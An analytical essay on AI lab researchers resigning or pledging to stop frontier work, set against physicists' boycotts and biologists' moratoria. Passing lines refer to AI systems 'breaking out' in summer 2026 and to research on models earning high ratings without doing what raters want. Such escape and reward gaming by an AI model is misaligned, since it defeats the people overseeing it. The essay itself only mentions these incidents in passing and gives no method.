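Anthropic's case for building dangerous technology is roughly that somebody will build it anyway, so it is better for careful people to be in front. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, did research on training models to operate computers, and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. He left around the end of August 2026 and explained why three months later in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He still thinks the company's founders were sincere and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cares immensely about the world. But he argues that people who believe this about themselves can justify almost any step that keeps them ahead.

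According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and finally came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would take over if it paused alone. Zarkesh thinks this reasoning gives staff a motive to think badly of competitors, because racing OpenAI is harder to defend if its leaders are also worried and well-meaning. He did not recognise how far this motive had affected his own thinking until he left.

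Jeff Wu left OpenAI in 2024 after six years, moved to Anthropic, and later left that too. He told New York Magazine that OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the danger and needed its competitors to be villains. Both companies ended up building stronger models. Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI in 2024, calls the underlying habit "moral debt". The company does risky things now to gain money and influence, promises to use them for good later, and can always delay doing so while a rival is still advancing.

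These accounts come from people who had decided to leave, and who may remember the arguments for staying as weaker than they seemed at the time. Zarkesh, at least, credits Anthropic with publishing valuable safety research, setting precedents for openness, and doing an enormous amount to raise awareness of the risks.

### How many people stopped building

Only capabilities staff can withdraw labour from building AI itself. Coxon, Zarkesh and O'Callahan clearly did so, and McCoy may have too. Kokotajlo, Leike, Robinson and Sharma worked on governance or safety, so their employers lost people whose job was to find and reduce the dangers. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once worked on long-term risks had left (Nolan, 2025). If this former employee's estimate is even roughly right, OpenAI became less able to notice danger but not much slower at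 building. Hirschman described this kind of loss of internal critics.

Safety researchers who resign on principle give up the work they think most needs doing, while pretraining researchers who do so give up work they think should stop. The distinction is not absolute, because losing an alignment researcher can also hurt a company commercially.

Both groups are tiny. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each employ thousands of people. Even if they had only 6,000 staff between them, a dozen public resignations in three and a half years would be one person in 500. Zarkesh remarks that few people leave Anthropic at all. Many more researchers are willing to sign a letter and keep their jobs. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed one calling for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning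 that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

Counting everyone who left a lab unhappy would inflate the number of researchers who objected to building superintelligence. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Alex Turner, known online as turntrout, left Google DeepMind because Google sold AI to the military without the restrictions he wanted. Other researchers have left DeepMind for reasons unrelated to ethics. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* describes frustration over access to Google's own chips, which the company was selling to rivals such as Anthropic.

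### What followed Coxon's resignation

Coxon posted his reasons on X on the evening of 8 September, and the *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive interview with him. By the next day, newspapers abroad had picked up the story, including The Straits Times in *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). His post passed 100 million views within days. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views in 2024, and Sharma's drew about a million in its first two days.

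Several Anthropic employees then publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that people at the company do earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, as Coxon had said. He put the chance above 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He thought the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, posted in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. He said researchers could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align them. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

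These replies are the clearest thing that Coxon's resignation brought about, because their authors were answering him. The July letter had already shown that many employees wanted a slower pace. Hubinger and Marks went further and described, under their own names and while still in their jobs, what their employer could not yet do. A junior researcher who had taken the company's confidence for granted could now see that the people in charge of safety did not share it. But both men stayed. Their posts made it easier to say that the work is dangerous, and also showed that a respected person can say so and carry on. (The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio has gone further and called on researchers to leave.)

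Politicians reacted within about two days. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", that a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and that a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. Coverage of the resignation also mentioned a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until there was a federal regulator. They had announced it the week before Coxon quit, so his resignation cannot have prompted it.

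Timing also makes it hard to credit Coxon's resignation with most of what the companies did. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic had made pauses of its own. Amodei published a three-step proposal for slowing frontier AI on 12 September, four days after the resignation, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. But Amodei had signed the July letter, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for "extreme caution" at about the time Coxon left. The summer's incidents had given the companies reason enough to act. At the end of September six of them promised President Trump that they would "self-police". One of the signatories, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, had called Amodei's concerns a distraction.

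By late November, Zarkesh could list real concessions. Anthropic had let outside evaluators work inside the company, delayed its next large pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. OpenAI had published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Labs normally keep these secret because they reveal how fast the labs are improving. Zarkesh regards the publication as a good-faith gesture towards competitors, though he notes that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a slowdown based on that measure. He praises these decisions but doesn't attribute them to anyone's resignation. Delaying the run slowed Anthropic far more than Coxon's absence from it could have.

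Coxon may have made it easier for others to go public, but nobody has shown that he persuaded another researcher to stop building. As far as one can tell from his own dating, Zarkesh quit about a week or two before Coxon. He says recent events compelled him to speak up, so the changed mood may have affected his letter, but probably not his decision to leave. Robinson based his case on OpenAI's failures, some of which came after 8 September.

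The size of his audience also does not show that his argument was better than earlier ones, since Hinton and Leike, who were far more eminent, had said much the same. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was readier to listen because opinion had turned against data centres during 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 64% of Americans thought it was not a good thing to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. He also points to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. PBS discussed the resignation alongside the summer's break-outs, which had given people something concrete to fear. Hinton had no such events to point to in 2023.

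### Leavers who went on building

Some people who leave a lab because they think its work is dangerous start another one. In 2021 a group of researchers who had left OpenAI, citing concerns about its governance, founded Anthropic and said they would put safety first. Five years later it was one of the two companies that Coxon accused of racing. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped up the race by pushing the frontier itself, by giving Chinese developers strong models whose outputs they could use to train their own (distillation), and by adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google. Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic, and Google would have competed with OpenAI anyway. But the founders' departure did not reduce the number of people building frontier AI, and it gave worried researchers another frontier lab to join. Leike, Wu and Coxon all went there after OpenAI.

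Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. According to Fortune (2024), his farewell statement seemed to suggest that he did not leave over safety, though others link his exit to disputes about it. The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and that it will keep safety ahead of capabilities. It raised $1 billion within four months, and its reported funding reached $8 billion after an investment by Nvidia. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, which aims to build AI that extends human will and judgement.

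The Economist counted 29 such "neolabs", independent laboratories that researchers had set up within two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Singh adds in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Most neolabs are not protests. Axios and others described a stream of senior people leaving Google in the summer of 2026 for rival labs, and Gruber (2026) described departures for a new company that four longtime leaders were starting. But with this much money available, a researcher who thinks OpenAI is careless has a comfortable alternative to refusing the work. They can raise a large sum to build superintelligence more carefully and describe that as acting on conscience.

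This makes the founders of safety-minded labs awkward allies for anyone who wants the work to become disreputable. They agree that superintelligence could be disastrous, but their example encourages younger researchers to believe that the decent response is to build it at a more careful lab. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, took a different course after leaving in 2024. He founded AVERI, an independent body that aims to audit the labs' procedures and safeguards, because he thinks companies should not audit themselves.

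## Pledges signed together: from the boycott of missile-defence research to AI

Coxon resigned alone, as did nearly everyone else who has left a frontier lab because of the danger. Scientists in other fields have sometimes refused as a group by signing a non-participation pledge, a promise not to do a particular kind of work.

Newspapers may report a pledge signed by a thousand physicists even if they would ignore an objection from one. Signing together also gives people protection that Rotblat's worried colleagues lacked, because an employer would find it harder to punish half a department than one objector. The names are public, so a researcher who thought few colleagues shared their doubts can check.

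Some signers of a pledge give up much less than others. An astronomer who promises never to design a laser weapon loses nothing, so a long list may contain few people whose refusal matters. People who want the work to stop can also free ride by leaving the sacrifice to others, and people who don't object to the work can take the grants that signers turn down.

### Eighteen German physicists

In April 1957, when the West German government was considering tactical nuclear weapons for its new army, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer called them "especially harmless weapons". University of Göttingen's *The "Göttingen Manifesto"* recounts that a group of nuclear physicists had already tried and failed to change the defence minister's mind. On 12 April, a week after Adenauer's remark, 18 of them published a reply written mainly by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. The signers included the Nobel laureates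 Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg.

Bopp, Born and colleagues described the danger of nuclear arms and asked the government to do without them. In one English translation of their text, they said that none of them "would be ready in any way to take part" in producing, testing or using atomic weapons. They promised to keep working on peaceful atomic energy.

The physicists gave up little by making this promise. West Germany had agreed in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, and the warheads that Adenauer wanted for the army were American, so nobody was going to ask Heisenberg to build one. Their real contribution was to lend their reputations to the opposition. The declaration made news around the world and helped set off a national protest movement in 1958. But Adenauer's party won an absolute majority in September 1957, and in March 1958 parliament voted to equip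 the army with weapons that could carry American warheads.

In a thesis on the eighteen signers, Lorenz finds that they acted together from different motives and treats their declaration partly as public relations for nuclear physics. Physicists who hoped to build reactors had an interest in separating their field from bombs.

### The boycott of Star Wars money

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. The proposal became a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. In the spring of 1985 the SDI office began recruiting university scientists and publicly said they were eager to take part.

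Physics Today reported that David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began a campaign in May and were circulating a petition by mid-June. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois. In the pledge, whose text the American Physical Society reproduces, signers promise "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encourage others to refuse too. They were withholding their approval as well as their labour, arguing that anyone who took the money would lend their university's name to a dubious programme just when its backers wanted prestigious institutions to help win over Congress. The Cornell physicist David Mermin thought that even applying for the money implied an endorsement that no disclaimer could cancel.

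By the end of September, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed the pledge, according to Physics Today. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported that in October it was on more than 40 campuses, and that a majority of the physics faculty at 12 of them and a third of Harvard's physicists had signed. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, and the organisers counted majorities in 59 physics departments. Kogut put the share of faculty who signed at the country's top 20 departments at 57%, and his *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* listed 21 Nobel laureates among the signers. The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI* reported a similar promise by more than 500 British scientists.

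The SDI office said it didn't need the signers. James Ionson, its chief scientist, told the Los Angeles Times that most of them worked in fields unrelated to the programme. The newspaper's article, *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, also quotes the office's spokesman, who said universities had sent 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and there was money for only a tenth of them. On those figures, nine in ten applicants could have withdrawn and the office would still have had as many proposals as it could fund, though it might have lost some of the best. Both men had an interest in playing down the boycott, but Gronlund conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

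Engineers were less likely to sign the pledge to boycott Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) research. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the engineering faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell engineer, J.R. Shealy, who saw SDI as a way to pay for his research on growing semiconductor crystals. Someone in his position could want the grant even if he thought the missile shield was absurd.

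The organisers also hoped to influence Congress. Physics Today's *SDI* lists the sums the administration requested and the smaller sums Congress granted.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2,001 | 1,621 | 19% |
| 1986 | 4,010 | 3,109 | 22% |
| 1987 | 5,406 | 3,530 | 35% |

Congress made the first cut in 1984, before the pledge existed. The cuts then grew, but the budget still more than doubled in two years. The members of Congress who wanted the cuts mostly gave reasons other than the boycott. In May 1986, 49 senators complained that the programme was heading for a premature decision and that its budget had grown faster than its technology. The Los Angeles Times reported in *'Star Wars' Funds in Deep Trouble, Rep. Aspin Warns* that Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said even very conservative members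 thought the programme too expensive at a time of high deficits. The boycott may have strengthened technical doubts by showing that many eminent physicists held them, but nobody can say how much it reduced the budget.

Scientists at industrial and government laboratories sent Congress a letter instead of a pledge, asking it to limit SDI to exploratory research. Physics Today explained that they had little control over where their funding came from, so for some of them a pledge might amount to a promise to resign. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun* counted more than 1,600 signers, many of them working on SDI, and reported that two senators leading the push for cuts sponsored the press conference. These scientists were the people best placed to withhold labour, and they promised nothing about their own work, but they may have influenced the Senate at least as much as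 the boycotters did.

Physicists could also learn their colleagues' views from a poll. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. Most physicists therefore accepted in principle the kind of research that the pledge asked them to refuse.

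This may be one reason why the signers put little pressure on colleagues who took the money. Some opponents at Cornell first wanted to ban SDI research from the campus. Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, believed they dropped the idea because a ban would be an administrative nightmare and a dangerous precedent, and he saw no real threat to scientists who wanted to do the work. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina of MIT, who was deeply concerned about SDI's goals, urged "extreme caution" about pressing colleagues. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, was less restrained, telling senators that he was not keen to see Pentagon money go to people who were outspoken in rejecting its aims, even for basic research.

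### Japan's scientists and the defence ministry

In 1950, a year after its foundation, the Science Council of Japan declared that Japanese scientists would never do research for war, because so many had helped the wartime government. The council is a public body whose 210 members represent some 840,000 researchers, according to The Japan Times (2017). It repeated the commitment in 1967, after it emerged that the American military had given money to the Physical Society of Japan.

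In 2015 Japan's defence ministry began offering grants for basic research that might be useful for future equipment. The Science Council of Japan responded in March 2017 with its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017), which affirmed the two earlier declarations and objected that officials would supervise the projects. The statement asked each university to review proposals that might serve military purposes and decide whether they were appropriate, but it did not tell researchers not to apply. A professor who wants a grant usually needs the university's consent, so universities could enforce the Council's recommendations even though the Council could not and no individual scientist had signed anything.

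Some universities were already doing so. Hanawa and Shinozaki (2017) record that Tohoku University barred its staff from applying in 2015 and 2016, although some wanted to and there had been no university-wide discussion of the ban. In 2018, Hokkaido University gave up a grant it had won.

Japan's Ministry of Defense counted 58 applications from universities in 2015, 23 in 2016, 22 in 2017 and 12 in 2018. The first drop came before the Council's statement and had other possible causes. The fund was tiny, and it had accepted only 9 of the 109 proposals it received from all applicants in 2015, according to *防衛省によるデュアルユース技術取り込みのための新たな仕組み「安全保障技術研究推進制度」の創設について* (阿曽沼 2015), an article by a defence official. The later decline is harder to explain this way, because the ministry raised the budget from 600 million yen in 2016 to 11 billion in 2017, according to its *安全保障技術研究推進制度の概要*, and universities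 still applied less. Researchers were turning away from a much larger sum of money, and neither the German declaration nor the American boycott clearly achieved that.

Japanese universities' reluctance to apply for the defence ministry's research fund did not last. They submitted 44 applications in 2024 and 123 in 2025, more than a third of the 340 the ministry received that year (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *安全保障技術研究推進制度 令和７年度の応募状況について*, 2025). Hokkaido University, which had returned its grant in 2018, was leading one of the fund's large projects by 2024.

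Japan's Ministry of Defense had made applying easier. For 2025 it added a type of grant that pays the full cost of research scientists propose themselves, so they would no longer be working on commission for the defence procurement agency. They keep the intellectual property, though they may have to license it to the state. The ministry's *安全保障技術研究推進制度の概要* (2025) also stresses that officials do not interfere in the research and that scientists may publish the results, which answers much of the Council's complaint.

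In 2020 the prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, refused to appoint six of the 105 members the Council had nominated. The media and opposition accused him of violating academic freedom, while critics of the Council accused it of a double standard on defence, as in the Japan Forum for Strategic Studies' *Leakage of Dual-Use Technology via Japanese Academia*. In June 2025 parliament passed a law to turn the Council from a state body into a separate corporation in October 2026. The norm had depended on university administrators, many of whom changed their minds within a decade.

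### The AI boycotts of 2018

AI researchers made three joint refusals in 2018, and none concerned superintelligence.

In February KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. In April more than 50 researchers from some 30 countries, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, announced a boycott. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He did so, and they called off the boycott within days. It worked partly because KAIST depends on foreign collaborators and could meet the demand without giving up much. The centre stayed open, and the signers had no means of inspecting it.

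In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technology, published a pledge on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" their development, manufacture, trade or use. About 2,400 individuals and more than 160 organisations signed at the start, including Google DeepMind and its founders. Most AI researchers do not design weapons, so for many the promise, like Heisenberg's, ruled out work they were not doing anyway. The pledge is also narrow, because a company can sell a military the software that finds a target without breaking it, provided that a person decides whether to fire.

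The third refusal was about publishing. Machine learning researchers make most of their papers free to read. When Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that would charge for access, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University organised a statement against it, and thousands of researchers promised not to submit to it, review for it or edit it. The journal opened in January 2019 and has become prestigious because it could draw on scientists in other fields and people who had not signed. The promise was easy to keep because the signers already had somewhere better to publish. The field's main conferences and journals remained free to read, probably more because of the signers' own publishing habits than because of the boycott.

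### Google's promise on weapons

Google's staff got a larger concession the same year. The company had a contract with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. After Google's involvement became public in March 2018, more than 3,000 employees, and later more than 4,000, signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wrote that Google should not be in the business of war, and asked him to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build technology for warfare.

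The letter did not commit its signers to refuse any work, but about a dozen employees resigned, and a group of engineers declined to build a security feature that Google needed for classified work. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract. A few days later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued Maven.

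In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI uses that it would not pursue. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and a colleague argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Management had made the promise, so it could withdraw it. If the 4,000 employees had instead promised not to do weapons work themselves, Google would have had to persuade them individually or replace them.

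In April 2026 Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at DeepMind in London, staged what she called a personal sick-out the next day, using sick leave and holiday to stop working. She had spent three years applying machine learning to electricity grids, about as far from weapons as work at DeepMind gets. She had also helped to organise colleagues against Google's military contracts, including its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In October she resigned. HR NEWS quotes her conclusion that petitions had not been enough: "We should have gone on strike this year". (DeepMind's union drive and Google's dismissal of earlier protesters belong with the law on objectors.)

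Liguori argues that attention to "rogue" models distracts from decisions executives are making now, and she does not think a superintelligence escaping control is the main danger. She says many colleagues accept military work because they think the West must defend itself against Russia and China. Anyone asking DeepMind's staff to refuse to build superintelligence would therefore be asking people who already disagree about what to object to.

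### Letters that ask others to act

The largest statements about superintelligence do not commit signatories to refuse work on it. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, another initiative of the Future of Life Institute, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last at least until there was scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* covered it. Most of them have never worked on AI, and a lab researcher could sign and go on training models, since the call is addressed to governments.

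"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter from lab employees, had 1,134 signatures on its first day. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names two of Anthropic's co-founders among the signers, alongside Amodei. The signers were asking for the means to slow down later if it became necessary, and nothing in the letter stopped Amodei from running Anthropic as before.

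The letter's supporters could reply that a personal promise would be pointless. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signers acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone. Anthropic had made the same argument in February, when it dropped its pledge to halt development. Someone who believes this can, without contradiction, call for a joint slowdown and keep working until it happens.

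OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the main employers, endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language. Yet a copy of the signatures from the day of publication, preserved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), lists 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names, even though the letter asked nothing of them. Some may have had harmless reasons, such as a dislike of publicity, but a pledge to stop work would probably frighten more of them.

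### A pledge that binds only if enough others sign

Under a conditional pledge, each person's promise takes effect only after a stated number of others have made it. This is meant to address both the fear of acting alone and the argument that one lab cannot stop by itself. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on an online forum, applies the idea to AI labs and was partly inspired by biologists who agreed to halt work on mirror life. The proposer could not run the scheme and offered it to anyone who could.

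It would go like this:

1. A survey asks lab employees whether they would sign some version of the pledge, and what would stop them.
2. If enough people are willing, a secure website collects signatures. Signers give their real names and prove where they work, but the site keeps the names secret.
3. The site publishes a running total for each lab without identifying the lab.
4. If at least N employees at every lab sign, the site publishes all the names, and each signer must "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

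The proposal suggests seven labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek) but leaves open N, the number of signatures needed at each lab, and K, the number of months signers would spend away from capabilities work. Suppose N is 100, K is three, and the labs have 340, 260, 180, 120, 105, 101 and 40 signatures. The total of 1,146 is about as many as signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day, but nobody has to do anything yet because the seventh lab is 60 short. If 60 more people sign there, all 1,206 must spend three months away from capabilities work.

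The rule protects signers from stopping while a rival lab carries on at full strength, but it also lets the least willing lab block everyone else. Lowering N would make the pledge easier to trigger but the stoppage less useful, since a lab with thousands of staff could probably manage without 30 of them. Signers could also still free ride, because nobody could force them to walk away once the names were out, though breaking a public promise would embarrass them.

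Verifying signers may be the hardest practical problem. The site has to confirm that each signer works at OpenAI, or a prankster could trigger the pledge. The obvious check is to email the signer's work address, but the employer may be able to read that message. According to the proposal, there is probably no way to do this without risk. A leak before the pledge is triggered would expose people who had been promised secrecy, possibly when only a handful had signed.

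Some foreign researchers would risk their right to stay in the country as well as their salaries. The proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents, but someone on an H-1B work visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. A lab's signers might therefore be mostly citizens with savings.

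Employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek could face government scrutiny as well as dismissal. If the pledge requires 100 signatures from each of those companies, it may never trigger, but if it leaves them out, some Western researchers will refuse to sign for fear of giving China the lead. The effect of excluding labs depends largely on how far behind they are. One commenter on the proposal estimated that the less careful labs, in which they included xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need at least xAI's staff to join. The proposer agreed that these labs were not far behind and that the period in which a walkout could make a large difference might be closing.

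The proposer thinks the pledge could be useful even if it never took effect. A public count of people willing to risk their jobs would be stronger evidence of concern than another open letter. A low count could also help by weakening the case for letting the industry regulate itself, although companies might cite it as proof that their staff are content.

The wording also does not specify where "AI model advancement" ends and safety research begins. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, draws the line more exactly in a personal pledge that depends on nobody else. He says it would have barred him from directly improving reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Many researchers regard this method as a safety technique, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. His pledge would also have ruled out work on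 making assistants "helpful, honest and harmless", and on the documents that specify how OpenAI's models should behave.

Gao says that he never did capabilities work at OpenAI, despite many opportunities. The closest he came was research on how models learn to get high ratings without doing what the raters really want, and there he deliberately studied the failure without trying to improve the training. Other researchers reply that anyone so careful to avoid capabilities work will contribute little to safety, because the same techniques serve both. Whichever view is right, Gao has told his colleagues what he will refuse to do, which they could not have inferred from his employer alone.

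## Moratoria agreed by biologists: recombinant DNA, H5N1 and mirror life

A moratorium is an agreed temporary halt to a line of research. Biologists have declared three since 1974, and some of those who stopped had a lot to gain from continuing.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed how to put such DNA into *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, which then copied it each time it divided. Biologists at a conference that summer worried about what else people might put into bacteria and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into it. The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed a planned experiment to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*.

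The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that Berg called seven scientists to a meeting at MIT in April 1974. The resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* that July. Boyer and Cohen were among the eleven signers.

In a 1974 letter, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. *E. coli*, the usual host for such experiments, lives in people's intestines and exchanges genes with other bacteria, so an altered strain might spread with effects nobody could predict. The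 signers admitted that they had little evidence of danger and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or lost.

They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Colleagues therefore knew what they had to stop, roughly when they would discuss starting again, and who might write the rules. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine, everyone observed the moratorium.

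About 150 scientists and a few lawyers met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The lawyers warned the scientists that they might be liable if somebody got hurt. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now wanted to drop the restrictions. Most participants agreed to resume most of the work as long as the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

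| Level of risk | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and probably very small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that should not be much more harmful or harder to treat | No drawing up liquids by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something that causes disease or disrupts ecosystems | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria |
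| High | The harm could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Weakened bacteria made agreement possible. Participants realised they could breed strains unable to survive outside a laboratory, which might make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They still deferred a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. They asked individual scientists to follow these proposals until national codes existed.

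NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after scientists had agreed to a voluntary moratorium, and made them a condition of its grants. Universities had to set up committees to check compliance, and a scientist who ignored the rules could lose funding. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave two patients abroad bone marrow cells treated with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his grants. NIH had begun relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s, as experiments turned up no sign of the feared hazards.

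### What Asilomar left out

Asilomar's organisers kept biological warfare and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Participants discussed whether an organism might escape, but spent little time on who should decide what biologists make or who would profit. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. In the 2015 essay *CRISPR Democracy*, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued that Asilomar is a poor model for governing gene editing because the experts defined the problem as one that experts could solve.

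The critics have a good case about the participants' motives. Many feared that Congress would write the rules if they didn't, and in 1977 biologists lobbied against bills that would have put the NIH rules into law and extended them to industry. But self-interest doesn't make the containment levels bad, and a wider agenda would probably have prevented agreement in a meeting of less than four days. Outsiders got a say later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, and a panel of local residents studied the issue for months before recommending that the work go ahead with extra safeguards.

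### H5N1 influenza

Berg's group stopped because they were worried about their own experiments, whereas the influenza researchers who stopped in 2012 mostly thought theirs were safe.

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely passes from person to person, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. That year Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin and Tokyo each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. They wanted to know whether the virus could cause a pandemic and which mutations health officials should watch for. Critics feared that an accident might release the virus or that somebody might copy the method. In December the US government, on the advice of a biosecurity board, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* remove key details from the two groups'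 papers.

On 20 January 2012, 39 researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause. According to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), they agreed not to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals or to experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and assured the public that the work had been safe. Fouchier said "It's a pity that it has come to this" and acknowledged that they worried the government would step in.

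Michael Osterholm, a member of the biosecurity board, correctly doubted that anyone could produce an international plan in 60 days. A World Health Organization meeting in February recommended continuing the pause until the authorities had settled the safety conditions, and the researchers agreed. Both papers came out in full that year. In October Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait for every country to decide. Dutch advisers had found the Rotterdam laboratory's precautions adequate, while Canada's health agency required the highest level of containment for the same kind of virus.

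Forty of the scientists who had joined the moratorium declared it over on 23 January 2013, according to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). They endorsed new experiments only in countries that had settled the safety rules. The United States, the largest funder of influenza research, had not yet done so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. WGBH's *Scientists Put an End to Moratorium on Bird Flu Research* (2013) explains that Kawaoka and others who relied on federal grants therefore could not restart their work.

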